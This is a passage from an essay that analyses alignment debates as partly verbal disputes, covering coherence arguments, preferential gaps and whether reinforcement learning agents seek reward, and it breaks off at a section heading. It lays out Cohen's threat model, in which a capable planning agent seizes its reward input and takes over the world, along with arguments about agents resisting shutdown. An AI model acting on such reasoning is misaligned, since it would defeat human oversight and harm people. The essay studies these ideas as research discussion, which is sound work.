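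Chalmers suggests a rough criterion, with two conditions, for when a new disagreement is part of the original one. If the parties agreed that the new sentence was true, they would agree that the old one was true, and if they agreed that the new one was false, they would agree that the old one was false. The new sentence "The robot will enter the nursery in fewer than 1% of customers' houses" meets only the second condition. If Ruth and Omar agreed that it was false, Ruth would join Omar in calling the robot unsafe, but if they agreed that it was true, Omar would still call the robot unsafe because of the three entries. Applied strictly, the criterion would therefore imply that their dispute was still wholly verbal. The looser requirement, that settling the new dispute would at least partly settle the old one, correctly counts the new dispute as part of the old one.

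Their predictions now differ too. If the company tried the robot in the houses of 1,000 randomly chosen customers, Ruth would expect about 3 entries and Omar about 20. Ten would be a reasonable dividing line, because there is well below a 1% chance of ten or more entries if Ruth's estimate is right, or of fewer than ten if Omar's is.

They also disagree about what to do, since Ruth would sell the robot now and Omar would wait for the trial. If the trial found only three entries, he would agree to sell it but still call it unsafe, and their dispute would again be wholly verbal.

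### When the tests fail

The method of elimination works only if the parties have enough other words to express their disagreement. Chalmers calls the lack of such words *vocabulary exhaustion* and imagines a language whose only predicate is "tall". Its speakers might really disagree about someone's height, but if they banned "tall", they couldn't state the disagreement.

The same thing can happen in a formalism that describes only which room a robot is in now. Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a robot was "obedient" because one thinks it cleaned one bedroom, as its owner asked, and the other thinks it cleaned two. If they ban "obedient", they can no longer state their disagreement, because it is about what the robot did earlier.

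Chalmers expects vocabulary exhaustion in English only with bedrock terms. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about which acts are right. If they ban "right", they still disagree about what people ought to do. If they ban "ought" and every other moral word, they may agree about everything they can still say, but that doesn't show their dispute was verbal.

People could easily abuse this exception by claiming that any favourite word is bedrock, but Chalmers thinks such claims are rarely plausible. If two people disagreed about whether a vehicle was a car but agreed about everything else to do with it, their dispute would clearly be verbal. But he offers no mechanical way to identify bedrock, and philosophers disagree about particular words. Chalmers counts "conscious" as bedrock, for example, whereas Daniel Dennett argued that once we know how a creature functions, including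 what it can discriminate and report, any further question about whether it is conscious is empty.

Sometimes the only disagreement left is about how to use the word. People who argue about whether Pluto is a planet might ban "planet" and find that they disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. Chalmers doesn't count this disagreement as part of the original dispute, because it affects what they say about Pluto only by affecting what they mean by "planet". Ruth and Omar could be in a similar position if they agreed about the robot, but she thought printing "safe" on the box would inform customers and he thought it would mislead them. The company could investigate this, but it would learn about its customers rather than the robot.

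Two people can also write down identical definitions and mean different things by them. Suppose Ruth and Omar both define a safe robot as one that does only what its owner intends. An owner tells the robot to clean every room, and it cleans the nursery while the baby is asleep. Ruth says the owner intended this, because the instruction covered every room. Omar says the owner didn't, because the owner would have made an exception if asked. Writing out the definitions doesn't reveal this difference, and the subscript gambit produces two words with the same definition.

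"Agent" can cause the same problem if both definitions contain it and neither explains it. The parties can find the difference by banning "intends" or "agent" as well, or by discussing a case like the sleeping baby. They can stop once they reach words they apply to the same cases.

### Precization, taboo words and double crux

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss developed an earlier method, *precization*, which he set out at length in *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953). One expression is more precise than another if its usual interpretations are some, but not all, of the other's. Someone who starts with "The robot is safe" might move to "The robot rarely enters nurseries" or to "The robot can't enter nurseries", and could then make either more precise. Næss didn't claim that anyone would reach a perfectly precise sentence.

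He was also interested in what he called pseudo-agreement and pseudo-disagreement, and researchers in his Oslo group used questionnaires to find out which expressions people treated as synonyms. Precization is closer to the subscript gambit than to the method of elimination, because it replaces a vague claim with several sharper versions of it. With the method of elimination, the parties can end up with a sentence that isn't a version of the original claim.

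The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recommended banning words three years before Chalmers published his paper. Yudkowsky's essay, *Taboo Your Words* (2008), is named after a party game in which players get a partner to say a word such as "baseball" without using it or obvious clues like "bat". In its main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says that it doesn't. Albert means acoustic vibrations and Barry means auditory experiences, so they have nothing to argue about once they stop saying "sound".

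Yudkowsky also uses the method to expose agreement that is only verbal. He guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years. He suspects that many of them would contradict each other if they had to describe what they expected to see without saying "artificial intelligence", "computers" or "think".

Yudkowsky's version is stricter than Chalmers's. He warns people not to replace the old word with a new one, and tells them to describe what they could observe and the mechanisms that produce it. Ruth and Omar would have to use their full definitions instead of "safe₁" and "safe₂", which would prevent the manager's mistake. But the rule leaves little room for bedrock disputes. If the Kantian and the consequentialist agreed about every observation and mechanism, they would have no way to say what they still disagreed about.

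*Double crux* is a technique for finding out why people disagree. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed it for workshops on reasoning. Suppose two people disagree about whether schools should require uniforms. They look for a second claim, such as that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. This claim is a double crux if they disagree about it too, and each would change their mind about uniforms if they learned they were wrong about it. They can then investigate the second claim, which is usually more concrete.

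CFAR tells people to clarify their terms before they begin, and counts it as a success if the disagreement then disappears. Ruth and Omar need this step in their second dispute. Ruth's belief that the test houses were typical is a crux for her, because she might call the robot unsafe if she gave up that belief. It isn't a crux for Omar, who would call the robot unsafe either way. It becomes a double crux only when they replace "safe" with "safe₁".

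*Double Crux*, a handbook chapter by Sabien, illustrates the danger of not checking what people mean by a term with a story about Sherman Kent, who worked at the CIA in the 1950s. Kent's analysts had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but when he asked what probability they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Sabien describes double crux as preliminary and says that it "has yet to receive formal study". One reader of the chapter complained that double crux encourages people to search their own beliefs when they should be looking things up. He had discussed a question much like whether a surgeon was operating correctly with several people who practised the technique. None of them knew the subject, but they kept looking for a crux among their existing beliefs.

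### Experiments with similar procedures

No one seems to have run experiments that apply these tests to disputes between alignment researchers, so the case for them rests mainly on argument and example. However, some recent studies have tried similar procedures on other disagreements, often using language models.

In *Illusion of Alignment*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for disagreements that people hadn't noticed. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn "Torch" before debugging it. The engineer studies PyTorch, but the lead meant an older system based on the programming language Lua. In their method, a language model uses the transcript of a conversation to write multiple-choice questions that are, in effect, attempts at separating cases. The participants answer separately, and if two of them choose different answers, they may have a hidden disagreement.

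The researchers tested this on 300 artificial conversations with planted disagreements. They scored each model by F1, which combines the proportion of its questions that exposed a planted disagreement with the proportion of planted disagreements it found. All nine models did better when they wrote questions than when they listed the disagreements they suspected, and the best score rose from about 34% to 49.5%. A small model trained for the task reached 51.8%, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement on the best general model. When the researchers told that general model about the participants' private goals and assumptions, its score rose to 82%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from what the participants had left unsaid, which is a reason to question the parties to a dispute instead of only comparing their papers.

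Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 18 real work meetings with 43 participants. The trained model's questions revealed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed they hadn't voiced. Participants judged that 94.5% of the differences in their answers to these questions reflected a genuine hidden disagreement. But the hidden disagreements included some about goals and plans, and nobody sorted the verbal ones from the factual ones. In the artificial conversations, about 24% of the disagreements were over the definition of a shared term. This share is weak evidence about real meetings, because the researchers planted at least one such disagreement in every conversation.

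Allen and Groth (2025) tried to separate disagreements about words from disagreements about facts in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*. They gave nine language models 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database, along with related Wikipedia text, and asked whether each statement was true. When a model rejected a statement, another model read its explanation and decided whether the disagreement was about the meaning of a word. On average, it classified 9.7% of the statements this way, or about 40% of those rejected. For example, one model denied that chocolate is "made from" sugar, partly on the grounds that sugar isn't a primary ingredient.

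No human checked these classifications, and Allen and Groth acknowledge that some may really be other kinds of error. The model's response rejecting the statement about chocolate also noted that the text didn't mention sugar as a material, so the rejection may have been based on the text and not on the meaning of "made from". The researchers could have checked this with the method of elimination, by asking the same model whether people add sugar when they make sweet chocolate. A yes would have strengthened the case for a verbal disagreement.

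*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing double crux. The experiment used expert-level exam questions on which two language models gave different answers, at least one of them correct. The models looked for the crux of their disagreement, and after each exchange they could keep or change their answers. A weaker judge then read the discussion and chose an answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate in which each model had to defend its original answer.

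Some of this improvement may have come from letting the models change their minds, which the debaters weren't allowed to do. Jiang and colleagues also tested the procedure on factual disagreements, using questions with known correct answers. They didn't test whether the models would notice that they agreed about the facts and were using a word differently.

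## What the utility function ranges over: the dispute about coherence arguments

Alignment researchers often use a *coherence argument* to claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will behave as if it were maximising expected utility, because any other behaviour would waste something the system values. Critics reply that this conclusion is either trivial or unproved. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the utility function ranges over snapshots of the world or whole histories, because the conclusion means something very different in each case.

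### The argument and the theorem behind it

Steve Omohundro published an early version of the argument in 2007, and Yudkowsky developed it in several essays. In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that pays someone a cent to throw a switch and then another cent to throw it back. He expects strong enough optimisation to remove any such mistake that a human could predict.

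Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If no expected utility function fits an agent's preferences, the agent will follow a dominated strategy in some situation.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So some expected utility function will fit a sufficiently advanced AI system.
4. A system like that is likely to pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

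A strategy is *dominated* if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A *money pump* is a series of trades that leads an agent to follow a dominated strategy. Some critics accept that a utility function will fit any capable system but deny that this means the system pursues goals. Thornley denies that such a function has to exist.

A theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s says exactly when there is one. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which assign probabilities to outcomes. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of some expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

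- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a p chance of X to a p chance of Y, when both lotteries otherwise give Z (for any Z and any p between 0 and 1).
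- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

The household robot's preferences show how the axioms produce numbers. The robot prefers a clean house to a half-clean one, and a half-clean one to a broken vase. The axioms guarantee a probability p that makes it indifferent between a half-clean house for certain and a gamble that gives a clean house with probability p and a broken vase otherwise. If p is 5/6, and we give the broken vase a utility of 0 and the clean house a utility of 1, the half-clean house must have a utility of 5/6. Independence ensures that the robot ranks more complicated lotteries by their average utility. The earlier utilities of −20, 5 and 10 represent the same preferences, because 5 is five-sixths of the way from −20 to 10.

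Waste, trades and money pumps aren't part of the theorem. It also doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so an outcome could be the state of the house at midnight or everything the robot did that day.

### A round trip

*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) describes an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco (A) to San Jose (B), $50 to go on to Berkeley (C) and $50 to return to San Francisco. Suppose the agent starts with $150, could have stayed put at any point, and likes having more money.

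Let u be a utility function over cities and money. Since the agent paid for each move, u(B, $100) must be at least as high as u(A, $150), u(C, $50) at least as high as u(B, $100), and u(A, $0) at least as high as u(C, $50). Then u(A, $0) is at least as high as u(A, $150), which contradicts the assumption that the agent likes money. So no utility function over cities and money fits the agent's choices.

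A utility function over histories can easily fit this behaviour. Let v be 1 for the history in which the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, paying $50 for each move, and 0 for every other history. The agent maximises v. It hasn't wasted $150, because it bought the trip it wanted. Similarly, a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home hasn't fallen for a money pump.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, shows that the same trick works for any behaviour. Take any policy π that always chooses a definite action. Let U(h, a) be 1 if π would take action a after history h, and 0 if it wouldn't. Over T steps, an agent that follows π scores T, and an agent that ever does anything else scores less. So π maximises U, whatever π is. (If the agent can affect how long it runs, U must also pay nothing after the first departure from π. Otherwise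 the agent might gain by departing once to avoid being switched off.)

Shah applies this to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Both maximise expected utility, but neither seems to be trying to achieve anything. So we can't infer whether a system will gather resources or resist shutdown just from knowing that some utility function fits it. The same point weakens the common warning that an AI system with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe. If the function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its designer accidentally assigns 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the function is slightly wrong but harmless. The warning applies to utility functions that get some broad feature of the world wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real.

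### Which outcomes did Yudkowsky mean?

Yudkowsky treats circular trades as incoherent, so he can't have been thinking of utility functions that range over arbitrary histories. Ngo therefore tries to work out what he did mean. The axioms describe an agent's hypothetical preferences at one moment, but Yudkowsky's conclusion is about observed behaviour over time. On Ngo's first definition, an outcome is a snapshot of the world with a fixed value. A coherent agent adds this value to the expected value of the best course of action from there, and always chooses the action with the highest total. On the second definition, an outcome is a whole history of the universe, so no series of choices is incoherent.

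The first definition gives the argument some content, but Ngo finds that it excludes goals people actually have. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world may not show at any single moment whether the author succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. Another example, which Ngo got from Shah, is a musician who wants to play all of a great song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

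The definition also has trouble with the round trip, the case it was supposed to handle. The traveller returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the journey. Strictly speaking, this is a different state from the one the traveller left, so the trip no longer reveals a contradiction. We could count only the features of a state that people consider important, but no theorem requires an AI system to ignore the details that people ignore. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor guide to real behaviour. He later added that he was no longer confident in the two definitions, though he stood by his overall argument.

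Both problems depend on how much of the past a state records. If it records everything, a function of states can express anything that a function of histories can, so it fits any behaviour. If it records nothing, a function of states can't express the author's goal. Someone who claims that capable systems will maximise expected utility therefore has to specify how much of the past a state records, because the four axioms don't.

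Most of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Shah disappears if we distinguish agents that maximise utility over coarse snapshots of the world from agents that maximise utility over histories. The traveller maximises utility over histories but not over snapshots. Both men could accept that every agent maximises something over histories, and that circular trading is wasteful for an agent that cares only about cities and money. They would still have to ask whether capable AI systems will care only about coarse snapshots.

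### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the dispute isn't only about the meaning of "goal-directed". Not every behaviour endangers humanity, so a concept of goal-directedness that fits every behaviour can't imply danger. According to the original argument, coherence and some other assumptions together lead to dangerous AI, while Shah argues that they don't. Under the method of elimination, people can stop using "goal-directed" and still disagree about whether intelligence gives a system a reason to do dangerous things.

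Grace makes two objections to Shah. The first is that he considers only what coherence logically rules out. Even if it rules out nothing, it could make some behaviour much more likely. The second is that a system may look coherent from outside without being coherent inside. In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then saves $1 by accepting a deal that allows only evening visits. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the original membership. A utility function over histories could make this count as coherent. But if the program internally favours a good membership and saving money, and weighs the two inconsistently, then the program, its designers and its users all have a reason to change it.

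She compares two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars behave identically for now, but the second will probably drive off once the couple settle their argument.

Grace then argues that becoming more coherent usually makes a system pursue its goals more effectively. A system that will trade one red ball for anything between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop a preference for some exact sequence of red and blue trades. With a consistent rate, it wastes less and so achieves more of its existing goals. But she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent and still haven't, and the pressure may not affect a system that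 has nothing like preferences.

The discussion under Grace's essay shows that they disagreed less than their titles suggest. Shah replied that she had mistaken his target. He accepted that if an agent already cares about reasonably simple things, coherence arguments tell us something about how it will behave. He denied only that they show that a superintelligent agent must care about anything. Grace then did something very like the subscript gambit. She distinguished *weakly* having goals, meaning some drive towards something at least some of the time, from *strongly* having goals, meaning pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. She suggested that coherence pushes systems from the first to the second, and that Shah doubted only whether every intelligent system has goals even weakly. He agreed that this was basically right. He later approved a summary that she wrote of the debate,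 AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*

They had also used "imply" differently. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, pointed out that in everyday English the word often means "make likely", while Shah meant "logically guarantee", and suggested replacing it with "entail". Shah's essay now has "entail" in its title, but it still had "imply" in 2019, when *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called the argument technically sound but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Shah also said that his argument, on its own, shouldn't strongly change anyone's estimate of whether people will build goal-directed systems. He and Grace would therefore disagree less about predictions than about what follows from coherence.

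Ngo had a different objection, which their agreement doesn't resolve. He said he didn't know what it means for a real system to become an expected utility maximiser, and didn't think anyone else did either. Grace relies on internal preferences, but she explains what a preference is by the behaviour it tends to produce. Ngo compared utility to the health points in a video game, where a character dies when the number reaches zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that a theory of health points would still help greatly in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo accepted this, but said people were using utility to reason about how to design AI systems, which is more like building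 the liver.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives a more definite idea of internal coherence. It starts with a program that stores Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. If one stored number is wrong, we can find the error by checking a few entries, without recalculating the whole list. A similar check works for a route planner. If it stores travel times to the airport of 60 minutes from A and 20 minutes from B, but getting from A to B takes only 10 minutes, at least one stored value is wrong. This answers part of Ngo's objection for systems that store such values, but it doesn't show whether a neural network stores any, or how to find them.

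### Must preferences be complete?

Thornley disputes an earlier step, the claim that an agent must fit some expected utility function to avoid dominated strategies. He argues that none of the theorems people cite for this claim states it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. Under this theorem, a policy avoids domination exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But one of the theorem's premises is that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

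Completeness is a stronger assumption than it sounds. An agent that faces two options has to do something, but it can lack a preference between them in two ways. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills and someone adds a dollar to one, you will prefer that pot. But if you have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, you may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. You then have a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and your preferences violate completeness.

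A gap seems to make a money pump possible. Someone who holds the egg and a dollar might swap them for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against a preference, but the person has lost a dollar. Thornley replies that the person could follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this policy, the person keeps the album after giving up the egg and the dollar. Refusing the second swap doesn't go against a preference either, since the person doesn't prefer the egg to the album.

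This policy never forces an agent to choose something it likes less, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the trades in advance and it can work backwards from the end. Suppose the agent gave up A and now has to choose between B and C. The policy forbids B, because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that knew which trades were coming would have seen that both options were worse than A, and would have kept A. Thornley later amended the policy to cover gambles. Under the amendment, an agent that chose a promising gamble and got unlucky can accept a slightly worse version of what it turned down, if it prefers that to what it now has.

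Not every such policy works. Thornley discusses one from John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for things it strictly prefers. This blocks the pump above, but the agent will also refuse to swap the egg for the album even when it could then swap the album for the egg and a dollar.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has constructed a money pump meant to exploit any agent with gaps in its preferences. His argument assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options the agent can still reach, regardless of what it turned down earlier. Thornley's policy violates this assumption because it requires the agent to remember what it refused. The coherence argument depends on whether advanced AI systems will actually ignore their past options, and Thornley sees no reason to assume they will.

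### The quarrel over the title

Thornley's title annoyed several readers. In his second sentence, he had defined a coherence theorem as one stating that agents who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility are liable to follow dominated strategies. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the title plainly wrong, because the theorems are real and have to do with coherence. He compared it to calling an essay "There are no voting impossibility theorems" and defining the phrase so narrowly that the famous theorems no longer qualified. Another reader counted any proof that an agent with certain principles has a certain property as a coherence theorem.

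This part of the dispute is verbal. If we separate the two senses of "coherence theorem", everyone can agree that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one in the broad sense but not in Thornley's. Thornley told one critic that he could reserve the phrase for whatever he liked, and the premise of the coherence argument would still be false. Habryka had also taken Thornley to be attacking the claim that every advanced AI system will maximise expected utility, which Habryka thought hardly anyone believed. Thornley explained that he was attacking the weaker claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility follows a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

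Yudkowsky accepted the challenge as Thornley meant it and tried to supply the missing theorem, so his objection was not verbal. He said that whenever an agent had no preference between two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a money pump, and the agent wouldn't object. He argued that this would establish completeness, and that the complete class theorem would supply the rest of the proof. Thornley replied that an agent following the policy he had proposed *would* object. Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of such an agent, and added that agents can also be dominated by passing up free money. Another commenter answered that someone with no preference between an apple and a banana can still accept a banana and $10,000 for the apple. The two sides disagree about whether a capable agent can have gaps in its preferences without losing anything, which a definition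 of "coherence theorem" would not settle.

Even this disagreement is partly verbal, because people use "preference" in two ways. Several commenters argued that decision theory treats an agent as a black box, so if an agent remembers its past choices and acts consistently with them, its behaviour as a whole fits a utility function and its preferences count as complete. Thornley answered that this use of the word is too loose for coherence arguments. Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. If it cares about flavours, it is following a dominated strategy, and we can predict that it will stop. If it cares about sequences of trades, the strategy isn't dominated and it has no reason to stop. We can't make a prediction until we say which it cares about, and once we do, its preferences about those things can be incomplete.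 This is the same choice between snapshots and histories that divided Yudkowsky and Shah.

Thornley's case is weaker where his assumptions fail. If an agent has turned down two options and unexpectedly has to choose between slightly worse versions of them, his policy forbids both. He pointed out that an agent with complete preferences can also end up with a dominated outcome if it is wrong about which choices it will face. But he also said he had become less convinced that advanced AI systems would know their trades in advance. He accepted that an agent with his policy must act as if its preferences were complete once it has faced enough varied choices, although that might take a very long time or never happen.

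Some readers took a middle position based on an agent that has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if all of them agree. Such an agent can have preferential gaps, and a theorem that Thornley cited represents incomplete preferences in roughly this way. The theorem is a coherence theorem of a kind, but the agent it describes behaves more like a committee than a single maximiser. Thornley has since proposed using preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown.

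### From theorems to training

More recent defences of the original argument rely less on theorems and more on how developers train AI systems. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks and reward them for the end result, such as a program that passes its tests. A model that goes round in circles wastes steps and scores worse, so training should discourage this even if the behaviour is consistent with some strange utility function. This gives a reason to expect capable systems to pursue outcomes, which Shah had said the theorems couldn't do.

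Some people count this as a coherence argument, while others reserve the name for arguments that begin with an agent's own preferences. This difference is also verbal, since both groups can agree that the argument depends on facts about training. They may still disagree about how much the argument shows. Training that rewards results favours models that get results, but a model could also care about how it gets them, such as whether it keeps its promises, as long as this rarely lowers its score.

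Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, give a different reason to question the use of states. The standard theory of reinforcement learning treats an agent as maximising reward, which relies on the assumption that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. But agents built from deep neural networks construct their own states from what they observe, and those states may never meet this assumption. If so, a utility function over world-states may be the wrong description of a trained agent, even if its reward depended only on results.

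In recent discussions, "coherent" often has another meaning, describing a system whose parts don't work against each other. A company with 100,000 employees can be far more capable than it was with ten, but much less coherent in this sense. Evidence that AI systems become less coherent in this sense as they improve wouldn't show that the systems were safe, and it wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about predictable waste.

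### Diagnosis

The dispute is partly verbal because four expressions each have two meanings. People who separate those meanings find that they agree about more than they thought.

| Expression | One meaning | Another meaning | Residual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maximises expected utility" | Over coarse snapshots of the world | Over whole histories | Will capable AI systems care mainly about outcomes? |
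| "Imply" | Logically guarantee | Make more likely | How strongly does pressure for coherence push systems towards goals? |
| "Coherence theorem" | A proof that agents who fit no expected utility function are open to dominated strategies | Any proof that links principles of choice to a property of the agent | None about the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem |
| "Preference" | A ranking of specified things, such as flavours | Any pattern of choice, including one that depends on the past | Can capable systems keep preferential gaps without losing anything they value? |

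The remaining disagreements call for different kinds of evidence. Mathematicians can show which policies protect an agent with gaps, and under which assumptions, but they can't show that training will produce such an agent. To look for gaps in a trained system, researchers could find two options between which it has no steady preference, then slightly improve one. If the system then reliably chose the improved option, it was probably indifferent. If its choices didn't change, it may have a gap, and the researchers could offer it the trades of a money pump to see whether it loses anything.

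## Training process or trained model: the dispute about whether AI systems seek reward

Some alignment researchers argue that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning system will try to seize control of its own reward. Others reply that such systems don't pursue reward. Both claims can follow from sound arguments because the two groups use formalisms in which reward plays different roles. In one, an agent chooses the actions it predicts will bring the most reward. In the other, a training program uses reward to adjust a network, which may never detect the reward.

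### Two jobs for reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent of the first kind. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, set out the mathematics behind such agents. The agent has a *world-model*, ν, which gives the probability of each observation and reward that could follow its actions. In simplified form, the agent chooses its action at step t like this:

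aₜ = argmaxₐ E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | h, a, ν]

Here h is the history so far, a is an action the agent is considering, γ is the discount factor, and rₜ and rₜ₊₁ are the rewards at the current step and the next. E is the average, under the probabilities in ν, if the agent takes action a now and keeps choosing in the same way. "Argmax" is the action with the highest average.

Suppose γ is 0.9, and a robot can either pick up one sock now, for a reward of 1, or fetch a basket now and collect several socks at the next step, for a reward of 3. The first plan is worth 1 and the second is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot fetches the basket.

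The second formalism describes *policy gradient* training, which developers often use for neural networks, including language models. The network acts, and afterwards a training program adjusts the network's parameters, θ, the numbers that determine how it behaves:

θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ, θ)

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old θ. The term π(aₜ | hₜ, θ) is the probability that the network gave to the action it took, aₜ, after the history hₜ. The symbol ∇ ("gradient") gives the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the logarithm of that probability fastest, which raises the probability too. The learning rate, α, is a small positive number that controls the size of the change. Gₜ is the *return*. As Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* explains, basic policy gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return, the discounted sum of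 the rewards from that step on:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

For example, a network might have a single parameter, θ, and make a robot pick up a sock with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 50% when θ is 0. If the robot picks up the sock and the learning rate α is 1, a return of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A return of 2 raises the probability to 73%, and a return of 0 leaves it at 50%. The return only weights the update, so the network doesn't need to receive it as an input or predict it.

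Both formulas contain the same sum of rewards. The planning agent predicts the sum before it acts and uses the prediction to choose an action. In policy gradient training, the training program calculates the sum after the network has acted and uses it to change the network.

Policy gradient updates tend to raise the average total reward, so engineers naturally describe this kind of training as maximising reward. That description applies to the training process and leaves open what the trained network is trying to do, if anything.

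### Why a planner would interfere with its reward

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the 2022 argument with a magic box that accurately displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions affect the reward, and at least two world-models fit everything it has seen. In what Cohen calls the *distal* model, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal* model it equals the number the camera records.

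The agent can find out which model is right. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent holds a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so it rejects the distal model.

An agent that follows the planning formula will now choose actions that keep a high number in front of the camera. Because it plans far into the future, it has a reason to prevent even a tiny chance that someone takes the paper away or a comet hits the camera. Cohen concludes that the best plan for a capable enough agent would be to take over the world and devote all available resources to protecting its reward.

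The argument has six assumptions. The agent must

- form hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a human;
- plan rationally when it is uncertain, and understand when information is worth having;
- have no strong initial bias against the proximal model;
- be able to test the two models cheaply;
- have some possible way to secure its reward;
- be able to beat less capable opponents, including us, when winning is possible.

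Not every agent meets these conditions. A program that has only ever encountered chessboards would probably favour the simple hypothesis, that reward comes from winning, over a complicated one about a computer on Earth. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards might decide that the experiment would sacrifice too much reward. Cohen and Hutter's agent from 2020 considers several plausible world-models and judges each plan by the worst of them, which discourages it from trying anything so new.

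### Why training with reward needn't produce a reward-seeker

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes a claim about trained networks. He calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. An example is a cleaning robot that would rather press its own reward button than put the trash away.

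Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash there, such as a tendency to grab trash when it is in the middle of the camera's view. At first the robot doesn't know about the button, so training can't reinforce any thoughts about it. Turner asks why the robot would want to press the button once it becomes clever enough to work out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, and a robot that cares about putting trash away would see that as a reason not to start.

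One reply is that training selects for networks that earn a lot of reward, so it should favour networks that seek reward. Turner answers that training equally favours networks that seek anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours networks that seek red objects as much as those that seek reward. Turner also points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced people who mostly care about other things.

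Theorems prove that some learning algorithms converge to a policy that maximises reward. Turner thinks these theorems are irrelevant to real systems, because they might require trying every action at least once, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself. If the theorems applied to people, he says, their own learning algorithms could make them travel across the world to take cocaine.

Turner also argues against treating reward as a utility function, because reward adjusts a network instead of ranking outcomes. This part of the dispute is largely verbal. In the comments, a coauthor of an earlier paper on how trained systems acquire goals replied that he was happy to call a rule for reinforcing computations an "objective", and that he and his colleagues had always understood how the rule worked. Turner agreed that they might differ mainly in terminology, but said that people who called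 reward an objective kept drawing false conclusions from it.

### How much of the dispute is verbal?

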